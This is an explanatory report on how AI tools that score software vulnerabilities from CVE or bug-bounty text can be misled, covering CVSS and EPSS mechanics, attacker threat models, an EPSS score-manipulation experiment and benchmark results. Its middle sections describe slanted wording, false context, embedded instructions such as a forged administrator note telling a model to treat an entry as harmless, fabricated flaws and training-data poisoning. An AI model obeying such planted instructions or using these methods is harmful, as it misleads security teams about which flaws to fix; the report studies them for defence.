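# Adversarial robustness of AI tools that assess security risk from vulnerability descriptions

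## What do AI security risk assessors read, and what do they decide?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as handing over another user's files or running a stranger's code. Large organisations learn of more flaws than they can fix at once, so their security teams sort them by urgency. Much of this sorting starts from a few sentences about which product has the flaw, what an attacker must do to use it and what happens then. Security teams increasingly give that text to an AI model. In this report, an *assessor* is the model together with its prompt and surrounding software. It reads a *vulnerability description*, which is any text about a flaw that is given to the assessor, and returns a severity, a priority or a verdict.

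An assessor can err because a description is vague, because its model is weak, or because someone wrote the description to mislead it. Adversarial robustness is, roughly, an assessor's resistance to deliberately misleading descriptions. How much it matters depends on where the descriptions come from and what decisions rely on the assessment.

### From discovery to the patching queue

Suppose a researcher finds that a file-sharing server will run code sent inside a malformed request. She reports the flaw to the vendor, either directly or through a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The vendor confirms the flaw, prepares a fix and publishes an advisory. Around the same time, the flaw receives an entry, called a CVE record, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE runs, largely with federal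 money. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the record's identifier and supplies its description. Many CNAs are software vendors, so the company that made the mistake often writes the official description of it. An identifier shows that a CNA accepted a report, but it does not prove that the flaw exists.

Vulnerability descriptions are short. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a median length of 271 characters, about two sentences, in a set of more than 31,000 records. The shortest description was 28 characters.

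The next step is enrichment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each CVE record and has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected product versions. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains that security teams rely on the enriched data to automate their defences and decide what to fix first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, has run an overlapping programme called Vulnrichment since May 2024. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page, the NVD displays scores from CISA and the CNAs with the contributor's name.

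An assessor can be used at several points in this chain. A vendor may use one to triage incoming bug reports before any record exists. A company may use one to score CVE records that nobody has enriched, or to rank the hundreds of findings that a scanner returns after comparing the company's machines with the catalogue. In each case the output determines the flaw's place in a queue, which a person or an automatic rule works through from the top.

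### How much the NVD still analyses

For most of its history, the NVD gave records a second review by someone with no stake in them, but these reviews have become rare. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every CVE record, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the three groups that still have priority: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order, which includes operating systems, browsers and identity systems. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had already given one. Users can ask for an exception by email.

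The NVD's dashboard showed the effect within a day. The security blogger Jericho (2026) recorded in *NVD Gives Up* that the queue of records awaiting analysis shrank from 32,495 to 3,255, while 123,755 of the database's 344,738 records were now marked "Not Scheduled". Poleg's dashboard, *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, is a better measure of the NVD's work because it divides the NVD's own severity ratings by all CVE records published in the same month. That share was above 90% in early 2024 and about one eighth in July 2026. This is one author's calculation, and analysts may still return to some of the July records, but the share fell because the NVD's output stayed roughly flat while publications tripled.

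The number of new CVE records has kept rising since then. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The NVD has 21 analysts, according to Just Security. Unless they have sped up sharply since the summer, they now rate only a small minority of new flaws.

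Most records still carry a severity score because the submitter supplied one. The US Department of Commerce's inspector general found submitter scores in nearly 80% of submissions and therefore judged NIST's own scoring largely redundant, according to Help Net Security's summary of the audit. That is reasonable as a way to reduce work, but relying on submitters' scores also removes a check, since the same party now often supplies both the description and the severity without independent review. In September, CISA conceded that submissions vary in quality (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Software will probably do more of the second review. NIST says it is developing automated systems, and in August it asked for public comments on preparing the database for AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

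### Severity, probability and response

An assessor may return one of three quite different things, and security products do not always keep them apart.

The most common decision is a severity rating under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). CVSS scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. The scores fall into five levels: None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

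The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST calculates the scores with a statistical model trained on observed exploitation and publishes them daily. A language model that reads a description may also output a probability, such as a "12% chance of exploitation", but this is the model's own estimate, not an EPSS score.

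Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, is a decision tree that leads to an action rather than a numerical score. The analyst answers a few questions about whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how much control it gives, and how much the affected system matters. In CISA's version, the actions range from "Track", meaning no special hurry, to "Act".

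The three outputs reflect the difference between severity and risk. Severity is a property of the flaw, while risk also depends on the asset (the particular machine and what it holds) and the threat (whether anyone is attacking). The flaw in the file-sharing server is equally severe on a disconnected test machine and on a public server full of payroll data, but only the public server needs work tonight. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) points out that a team cannot tell from a CVSS score which of its systems outsiders can reach, or whether existing controls would stop the attack.

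Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen, so a team that treats every high severity score as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that no one ever uses. Waiting for proof of exploitation is also dangerous. For high-severity flaws that attackers did exploit, the security company Rapid7 measured an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, Help Net Security reports.

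US federal policy has moved towards prioritising flaws by risk for this reason. In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services, lists the directive's four factors as public exposure, known exploitation, automatability and technical impact. The worst combination carries a three-day deadline, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). The patching company Automox describes the scheme as a decision tree and notes that CVSS is no longer the required input.

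The description still matters, because an assessor would try to infer automatability and technical impact from it. The assessor can't infer public exposure from it, because a CVE record doesn't show where a particular company has installed the product. An assessor that reports "risk" without data about the company's own systems is assuming facts about those systems.

### How CVSS turns a reading into a number

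CVSS version 3.1, which most research on automated scoring uses, has eight base metrics. The scorer picks a value for each metric from a short list, and the resulting string of values is the CVSS vector.

| Metric | What it records | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success needs special conditions | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
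| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a victim must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses into components under another authority | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secrecy | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
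| Integrity (I) | Unauthorised alteration | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | Loss of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The formula combines the weights in two parts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

ISS is the impact sub-score. If Scope is Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is Impact plus Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If Scope is Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before it is capped and rounded up. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

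In the earlier file-sharing server example, an attacker anywhere on the internet can send the request, needs no account or help from a user, and gains full control. In the table's abbreviations, the vector begins AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U and ends with High for all three kinds of damage, written C:H/I:H/A:H. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. ISS is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, so Impact is 5.87. The sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8, which is Critical.

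If an assessor wrongly concludes from the same description that the attacker must already be working on the machine (Attack Vector: Local) with administrator rights (Privileges Required: High), exploitability drops to 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80. The other six readings, including those for damage, stay the same, so the sum drops to 6.67 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium. Misreading only Attack Vector would give 8.4, and misreading only Privileges Required would give 7.2, both of which are still High. Because the arithmetic is exact, any uncertainty about the score comes from how a few phrases are read.

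FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023, with more detailed base metrics and new supplemental ones. It separates conditions in the target's set-up from the difficulty of the attack, and replaces Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for systems beyond it. The score comes from a lookup table of ranked metric combinations instead of the formula used in version 3.1. The scorer still has to extract the metric values from a text.

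### Two designs, and how well they read ordinary text

One way to build an assessor is to train a classifier on thousands of past descriptions and the vectors that people assigned to them, so that it learns which wording goes with which value. The simplest classifiers only weigh words by how often they occur in a description and how rare they are elsewhere (TF-IDF). CVSS-BERT, which Shahid and Debar published in 2021, applied an early language model to the same task and is now mainly of historical interest. The other way is to prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions and the description, and ask it for the metrics. This needs little or no labelled data and lets the developer add context about the company's systems, but it also puts the developer's instructions in the same input as text written by a stranger.

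Jafarikhah and colleagues tested the prompted design on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. Each model received the descriptions with two worked examples and had to give a value for each of the eight metrics. The researchers then compared the answers with the vectors in the CVE list. The baseline in the table below is the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common value.

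| Metric | Baseline (%) | Weakest of the six (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Privileges Required | 49.5 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| User Interaction | 63.3 | 75.2 | 89.0 |
| Scope | 67.8 | 69.5 | 76.7 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4 | 56.5 | 76.1 |
| Integrity | 37.3 | 55.7 | 78.1 |
| Availability | 39.7 | 51.1 | 68.0 |

GPT-5 averaged 79.0% per metric against a baseline of 57.4%, and only Gemini beat it on any metric (Attack Vector, at 89.4%). On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 beat a fixed guess by less than a point, and the other five models did worse than the guess. A vector needs eight correct values, so if GPT-5's errors were independent, only about 15% of its vectors would be entirely correct. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but the paper does not report it.

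All six models predate 2026, and newer ones may well do better, but it is hard to guess by how much because part of the problem lies in the vulnerability descriptions. On Availability, all six models got the same 28.7% of records wrong, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only about a point over GPT-5 alone. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that the descriptions often omit what a scorer needs. Some of their evidence is weak, since they asked GPT-4o why it had erred and models explain their own mistakes unreliably, but the shared errors also support the conclusion. They also found that accuracy jumped when the prompt included the CVE identifier, because the models then recalled the published vector, so a test that includes the identifier partly measures memory.

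In an October 2026 study, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 records from 2024. The model is small enough to fine-tune in two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. Splitting by date matters because CVE descriptions closely resemble one another, and a random split would let near-copies of the test descriptions into the training set.

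The trained model named the right severity level for 69.9% of the records and the exact vector for 48.8%. In another 25.5%, it got one metric wrong. Word-weighting with logistic regression, a much older method, reached 67.1% on severity, which suggests the descriptions are formulaic. Without training, the same small model named the right severity level for 20.8% of a sample of 2,000 records, and the score it stated matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases. Computing the score from its vector by formula raised its severity accuracy to 43.5%. Developers who use a small prompted model should therefore calculate the score with ordinary code.

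The trained model often overrated severity. It gave 20.0% of the records a score of 9.8, compared with 10.5% in the NVD's data. Fewer than half of the flaws it called Critical were Critical, and it still missed 23% of those that were. Dixit and colleagues attribute some of the inflation to terse descriptions. For CVE-2024-0003, the model answered Critical although the recorded vector requires elevated privileges, which the description did not make clear. When a description left out such details, the model fell back on the usual scores for similar flaws.

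The two studies use different labels, years and measures, so comparing their results does not show which design is better. The results also do not carry over to bug bounty reports, which are longer and written to argue a case. Both studies count an answer as correct if it agrees with the recorded human judgement, but human judgements are inconsistent. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite work by Wunder and others in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again.

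### What robustness means

All of these figures are for text that nobody wrote to mislead an assessor. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an assessor still returns the output the facts support when someone writes or alters the description to mislead it.

Let f(x) be the assessor's output on a description x, and let y be the output that the facts about the flaw support. Accuracy is the share of ordinary descriptions for which f(x) = y. Let A(x) be the set of texts that a given adversary could submit in place of x without changing the flaw itself. The assessor is robust at x against that adversary if f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). A single text in A(x) that produces a wrong output therefore means the assessor is not robust at x, however accurate it is on average. Testers can try only a sample of A(x), so an assessor that passes may still fail on a text they did not think of.

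Run-to-run consistency, which means that f gives the same answer each time it receives the same x, is another separate property. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and developers can reduce the variation by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, as Jafarikhah and colleagues did where the model allowed it. This makes an assessor more repeatable but doesn't prevent a misleading description from producing the same wrong answer every time.

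A good result on one property can hide failure on another. A program that rated every vulnerability "Critical" would be perfectly consistent, and no author could get it to lower a score, but it would be useless for sorting. An assessor with 90% accuracy on honest records might change its answer on most of them if an author who wanted a different score rephrased the text. A robust assessor should still change its score when a revised description adds a true fact, such as that the attack needs an administrator's account. The hard case is a description that states a falsehood clearly. An assessor can then interpret the text and apply the formula correctly but still return the wrong severity, because the text never contained the facts that determine y.

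## Who could manipulate a vulnerability description, and what would they gain?

An assessor's robustness depends on who is trying to mislead it, because different people control different texts. A vendor that writes its own CVE record chooses every word, but an outsider who wants to hide the same flaw can usually only publish something about it elsewhere and hope the assessor's software retrieves it.

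Security researchers set out such differences in a *threat model*, a list of assumptions about the attacker. Five assumptions matter for vulnerability descriptions: the attacker's goal, the text or signals they control, what they know about the assessor, how many attempts they get, and what constraints they face.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, give a threat model for AI tools that analyze security logs. Their attacker is an intruder without a password who wants the model to label a malicious event harmless. The intruder controls parts of the log because a server records much of what a visitor sends it. The intruder knows that some model analyzes the log but has not seen its prompt. The model can't run commands or delete evidence, so the intruder gains only by changing the model's reports to the defenders.

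Most of this carries over to vulnerability descriptions, but the text is harder to deliver. A log entry reaches the model automatically, whereas a bug report goes to a bounty platform or a vendor, and a CVE record needs a CNA to accept it. The text therefore has to look like a plausible report. A triager may try to reproduce the bug, and a programme may ban someone who keeps filing bad reports. A CVE description also has little room for invented background, while a bounty report can include several paragraphs of argument.

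Here too, a sensible default is to assume that the attacker doesn't know the prompt, although one who guesses which commercial model an assessor uses can test texts on the same model in private. Attackers differ more in how many attempts they get to find a text that works. A bounty hunter learns the outcome of each report and can file another, and anyone can check the daily EPSS scores to see whether one has changed.

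| Actor | Goal | What they can write | Feedback they get | Is the incentive documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunter | Inflation | The whole report | A decision on every report | Yes |
| Vendor | Deflation of its own flaws | The advisory and, if it is a CNA, the CVE record | Published scores | Partly |
| Intruder | Deflation of a flaw in use | Public posts, web pages and code | Public scores, but rarely a company's own rankings | No, hypothetical |
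| Saboteur | A flooded queue | Reports, posts and code in bulk | Published records and scores | No, hypothetical |

### Who gains from a wrong score

The evidence is strongest for bounty hunters. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, note that rewards typically grow with severity and that reports routinely describe what a flaw "could lead to". The developers of SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs, complain of the same incentive in CVE records. They say outsiders earn prestige or money according to how many CVEs they write and how severe these are, which leads to a stream of minor bugs with exaggerated claims. For example, CVE-2021-20227 describes a bug as allowing remote code execution, but SQLite's developers call that claim misinformation and say they know of no harm the bug can do.

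They are a party to the dispute. But exaggeration matters even if nobody meant to fool an AI model, because what a reporter exaggerated for a human triager reaches the AI assessor unchanged.

An inflated score doesn't always involve dishonesty either. On Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, the vendor and the reporter agree on the severity during triage. Feng and colleagues describe a report about a missing password check when a user changes an account's e-mail address. The agreed Huntr score was 8.1, while the NVD gave the flaw 3.5. The higher score counted a full account takeover that the reporter had never claimed. Tests of assessors also use negotiated scores like this one as the correct answers, which makes it harder to tell an inflated score from a defensible one.

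A vendor has the opposite interest, because a Critical flaw brings bad publicity and emergency work for its customers. Vendors that act as CNAs have a well-documented opportunity to understate their flaws, but there is much less evidence that they use it to mislead assessors. Vendors also have reasons to be frank. They may want customers to install a fix quickly, and an understated advisory makes them look terrible once attackers exploit the flaw.

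SQLite's developers publicly argue down the severity of CVEs about their software. They maintain that nearly every one requires an attacker who can already run database commands of their choosing, and that such an attacker could exhaust the machine's memory or processor without any bug. The argument is reasonable, and readers can check it. The developers don't write or control the CVE records, so they publish their objections on their own website. An assessor that searches the web would find this page and would have to determine how much weight to give the developers' opinion of their own product.

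An intruder who manipulates vulnerability descriptions is hypothetical for now. Someone breaking into companies through a particular flaw would want defenders to rank it low for as long as possible. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, the EPSS developers Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) considered a related possibility, that attackers might come to favour flaws with low EPSS scores because defenders would leave them unpatched. They knew of no evidence that anyone had done so.

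An intruder can rarely edit the CVE record, and any advantage from a misleading description ends when someone observes the attacks, since known exploitation is a reason to patch regardless of what it says. But even a short delay in patching could be valuable, because exploitation often starts within days of disclosure.

A saboteur would want to overwhelm defenders with work. That motive is also hypothetical, but other people already produce the kind of junk a saboteur would need. VulnCheck's *Death by 20K PoCs* (2026) describes how the company's staff review supposed exploits for known flaws on the code-sharing site GitHub. They accepted about 51% of these over the past couple of years and about 45% so far in 2026. Most of the rejected repositories contain no exploit, and AI tools are increasing their number.

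Some fake exploits are meant to infect the people who download them. Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT* describes malware called WebRAT that criminals distribute through repositories posing as exploits for recent flaws. These criminals probably don't care which flaws anyone patches first, but their fakes still suggest to automated tools that a working exploit exists.

### Four ways to mislead an assessor

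The same invented flaw can illustrate both slanted wording and false context. Suppose a photo gallery program crashes when an administrator imports a malformed image, then restarts automatically a few seconds later. Nobody has shown that the crash has any other effect. The CVSS vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:N/A:L, which gives a score of 2.7 (Low).

**Slanted wording** uses true or conditional statements to suggest more, or less, than anyone has shown. A bounty hunter might write: "One malformed image knocks the gallery offline for every visitor until it restarts seconds later, and crashes of this kind could lead to code execution. The import page requires an administrator account." None of this is false, but an assessor that treats the possible code execution as demonstrated will set all three impact metrics to High, for a score of 7.2 (High).

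**False context** consists of untrue claims about the flaw or its setting. The report might include the claim that "anyone can import an image without an account". If the assessor accepts this and reads everything else correctly, Privileges Required changes from High to None and the score becomes 5.3 (Medium).

In this example, the false claim moves the score less than the slanted wording does, but it is harder to defend against. A careful reader can still work out the correct vector from the slanted report, because it states what happened and who can cause it. A reader of the false report would have to check the software or another source.

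An **embedded instruction** is text in the description that the model treats as a command, such as to return a particular severity. It need not include any evidence about the flaw. Prompted assessors are susceptible to it because they receive their instructions and the description in the same input.

A **fabricated vulnerability** is a reported flaw that does not exist. The correct response is to reject the report, not just lower its severity. A CVE identifier doesn't prove that the flaw exists. For example, SQLite's developers list CVE-2021-45346 as misinformation and say it isn't a bug in their software, though a false record can also come from an honest mistake.

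A single text can combine these methods. Pandey and Bhujang tested log entries that contained a forged note from a security administrator and an order to treat the entry as harmless. The claim of authority is false context, and the order is an embedded instruction. The distinction is still useful because a filter that removes commands would leave a false statement about administrator accounts untouched.

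All four methods attack a model that has already been trained. The assessor can be written as f_θ(x), where x is the description and θ is what the model learned in training. The attacker replaces x with a different text x′ without changing θ. *Poisoning* the training data instead changes θ, so the model may later give wrong answers about descriptions that nobody has altered.

According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, records of actual exploitation train the EPSS model but do not enter its daily scoring, which relies on signals such as published exploit code and online discussion. Publishing a fake exploit therefore manipulates an input and can change the score the next day. Sending fake attacks to the sensors that record exploitation would poison the training data, with no effect until FIRST's team retrains the model. For the 2023 version, Jacobs and colleagues counted every recorded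 attempt, successful or not. They could not reliably separate researchers' traffic from criminals', but believed that researchers caused only a small part of the total.

An attack on the input can turn into training-data poisoning over time. If nobody corrects a slanted CVE record and its inflated score, both may end up in the next classifier's training set, even if the person who wrote the record didn't plan this.

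### The experiment on EPSS

The best-known attempt to change a public vulnerability score targeted EPSS. Ikar (2024) reported it in *Exploiting Trusted Systems* while working as a data scientist at Morphisec, a security company that sells its own tool for prioritising vulnerabilities. People outside FIRST control many of the signals EPSS uses, although EPSS does not read descriptions as a language model does.

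Version 3 of EPSS, in use at the time, had 1,477 input variables. Three were yes-or-no flags for exploit code on three public sources, including GitHub. Three more counted Twitter posts about the flaw over the past 7, 30 and 90 days, and Jacobs and colleagues wrote that they made no attempt to validate these posts or filter out automated ones. Another 147 recorded whether phrases such as "remote attacker" appeared in the CVE description. The presence of "remote attacker" was the second most influential variable in the model, after the number of references in the record, so whoever writes a CVE record also has some influence over its EPSS score.

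Ikar chose CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw with few Twitter mentions and no exploit code on GitHub. He published AI-written posts about it and created a repository labeled as an exploit that contained only an empty file. He reported that the score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving the flaw from the 41st to the 51st percentile of all scored vulnerabilities.

Those scores must be percentages, although EPSS probabilities run from 0 to 1. Jacobs and colleagues found that only 7.3% of CVEs scored 0.088 or more, so a flaw with a probability of 0.1 would have been far above the 41st percentile. So the estimated chance of exploitation rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. The percentile jumped because so many flaws score close to zero that a tiny increase moves a flaw past thousands of others.

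A security team would hardly have noticed the change, because the manipulated score was still only about a sixtieth of 8.8%, the cut-off Jacobs and colleagues use for a strategy that would catch 82% of exploited flaws. The percentile is more misleading. GitHub announced in *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025) that its alerts about flawed software components would show both the score and the percentile. A developer who looked only at the percentile would have seen this flaw move from the lower half of the list to the upper half.

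The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Ikar tested one flaw, had no untouched flaw for comparison, and changed both signals at once. He acknowledged that something unrelated might have caused it, but thought this unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

Ikar's Twitter posts may have had no effect. Cyentia Institute (2023), the research firm that hosted EPSS at the time, announced that it had lost free access to Twitter data and would not pay for it. It last collected that data on 12 July 2023, well over a year before Ikar published his result. Unless EPSS had another supplier, his posts never reached the model, and the empty repository is the more likely cause. If so, the manipulation took less effort than Ikar thought, which makes the result a little more worrying.

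The EPSS maintainers do not appear to have answered him publicly. They had discussed the general problem in 2023, when Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged that someone might manipulate data from GitHub or Twitter. They had no evidence of such attacks, thought using many separate sources would reduce an attacker's influence, and left a closer study for later. Ikar's result fits that view reasonably well, since faking one or two signals moved the score very little. It doesn't show what would happen if the flaw were already close to a cut-off, or if someone faked many signals together.

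Later versions of EPSS changed the inputs. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, announced that the model would use mentions from hundreds of websites and feeds, drop a few sources that had stopped updating, and stop scoring rejected CVE records. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* set the release of version 5 for 15 June 2026 and promised a better classifier for recognising published exploit code. According to the company's account of WebRAT, its exploit classifier uses language models to examine the code in a repository, and a second, conventional model then decides whether it is an exploit. An empty file should be much less likely to pass that check.

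Neither announcement describes these changes as a response to manipulation or reports a test with faked signals. The company's headline result for version 5 is a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. This score measures how well the model ranks flaws that attackers have exploited, and it provides little evidence of how well the model resists faked signals.

Version 4 also created a new route for influence by taking severity data from the organisations that submit CVE records when the NVD has not supplied its own. This fallback has probably applied to a large share of new flaws since the NVD cut back its reviews in April 2026, though it looked minor in March 2025. As a result, a vendor's rating of its own product can now affect the estimated probability of exploitation as well as the severity.

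### Why deflation and inflation do different damage

The damage from either kind of error depends on how many vulnerabilities a team can fix. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies. The median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%.

Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and fixes 155 a month, working from the top of a ranked list. An attacker makes the third most urgent flaw look less serious, so that it drops to position 600. Even if no new flaws arrive, the team won't reach it until the fourth month. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it, so one successful manipulation exposes the company to the full damage the flaw can do.

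Suppose a bounty hunter inflates a harmless flaw from position 600 to position 3. The team wastes time investigating and fixing it, and the flaw at position 155 waits until next month. The delay probably does little harm, because that flaw was the least urgent the team had planned to fix. The company may also pay a larger bounty than it should. A saboteur would need to place 153 inflated entries above the third most urgent flaw to push it out of this month's work.

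EPSS researchers evaluate a team's patching by its *efficiency*, the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploit, and its *coverage*, the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes. A deflated score on an exploited flaw directly lowers coverage. An inflated score on a harmless flaw lowers efficiency, and it lowers coverage only if the wasted work keeps the team from fixing an exploited flaw.

Efficiency is poor even when nobody is cheating. Empirical Security calculated that attackers exploited only about 6% of the flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more in the following 30 days, so one more harmless flaw near the top of the list would not look unusual. For the same reason, steady inflation by many reporters can do more damage than any single exaggeration suggests. Feng and colleagues point out that triage can tolerate errors that overstate and understate severity equally, but errors that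 mostly overstate it reorder the queue without anyone noticing.

Someone is also more likely to catch an inflated rating than a deflated one. When a flaw is rated High or Critical, an engineer looks at the software and may discover that the report overstated the flaw. Engineers have less reason to look at a flaw rated Low, so a deflated rating can stay in place until the flaw reaches the top of the queue or an attacker uses it.

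## How far does slanted wording shift a severity score?

No published experiment seems to have compared severity scores for neutral and slanted versions of the same bug reports. The closest evidence comes from ordinary bounty reports, whose writers had a reason to exaggerate. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng and colleagues gave such reports to eight language models, which scored them too high far more often than too low.

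### The benchmark

Feng and colleagues collected 4,281 public reports from the bounty platforms Huntr and HackerOne. They tested the models on 240 of the Huntr reports, because Huntr publishes the full CVSS vector from triage. According to those vectors, 43 of the flaws were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None.

Each model had to return a CVSS score. The four prompts were a plain request and a request to work through the metrics first, each with and without one annotated example. DeepSeek-R1 works step by step by default, so it received only two of them, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned the four smallest models on the remaining 4,041 reports. For comparison, they used a program that always returns Medium and a word-weighting method like the one in the first section.

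| Predictor | Correct level, lowest to highest prompt (%) | Correct level after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.58 to 49.58 | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.75 to 49.58 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.92 to 45.42 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.75 to 45.00 | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.00 to 43.75 | 47.08, then 56.25 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.25 to 42.08 | 34.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.17 to 38.75 | 50.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.33 to 37.08 | 47.50 |
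| Word weighting | 42.92 | |
| Always Medium | 39.17 | |

The best prompted result, 49.58%, is about ten points above always answering Medium. With only 240 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so even the lead over word weighting is barely larger than the noise. The choice of prompt made little difference for the large models. Small models gained a lot from the annotated example, but mostly because it stopped them from giving unusable answers. With the plain request, Llama 3.1 8B refused to score 70 of the 240 reports and Mistral 7B answered some other question 116 times.

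The 56.25% for Qwen came from an extra round of training. It is an optimistic upper bound, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings based on results from the same 240 reports.

### Which way the errors go

Across the 30 combinations, the model overestimated the severity of 45.4% to 91.0% of reports and underestimated it for 7.2% to 47.9%. The errors were also large. In every combination, the average error was at least 1.58 points, and the model missed the agreed score by more than three points on at least 14.6% of reports.

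These ranges overlap a little. A combination that underestimated 47.9% of the reports can't have overestimated more than 52.1%, so at least one of the 30 combinations was close to balanced. The upward bias is a strong general pattern, but a developer can't assume every model has it to the same degree.

The models' errors were most obvious for minor flaws. With an annotated example in the prompt and no instruction to reason step by step, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none rated more than ten reports Low in total. Each model rated between 75 and 123 reports High, when 77 should have been.

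Cautious guessing wouldn't produce this pattern. A program that always answered Medium would underrate the 120 High and Critical reports and overrate only 26. The word-weighting method made errors much like that program's. It placed at least 151 reports in Medium and never correctly identified a Critical one.

### Three reading errors

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with the agreed vectors for three randomly chosen reports and the only report with severity None. They found three recurring errors.

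One was to treat possible damage as demonstrated. A reporter described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files on a server, and added that someone could use it to plant login keys or a webshell, a page that runs the attacker's commands. The agreed vector set Confidentiality to None because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every usable model rating was High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files allows code execution, which exposes data.

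Whether that counts as a mistake is debatable. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" across different installations. Under the scoring guidance reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, analysts may consider only a reasonable final outcome they are confident in. Someone who can plant a login key can probably also read files, so an experienced analyst might also have chosen High. The better objection is that the reporter suggested these steps but did not demonstrate them.

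The models also treated severe damage as a change of Scope, a metric that doesn't depend on the severity of the outcome. Feng and colleagues tested an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification in which a Microsoft Word flaw lets an attacker compromise all the host's system files. The official rating is Unchanged, because Word and the files it can reach come under the same authority. All eight models rated it Changed. A newer model got it right, though it may have memorized the example. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake on one of the four real reports.

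The remaining error was assuming the worst about missing details. Models often flagged a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity. Sometimes the details were behind a dead link, or the reporter had assumed that the vendor knew them. Reports about software libraries often leave out which programs call the faulty function. Attack Vector is Network if a web server passes the function data from strangers, but Local if only a local program uses it.

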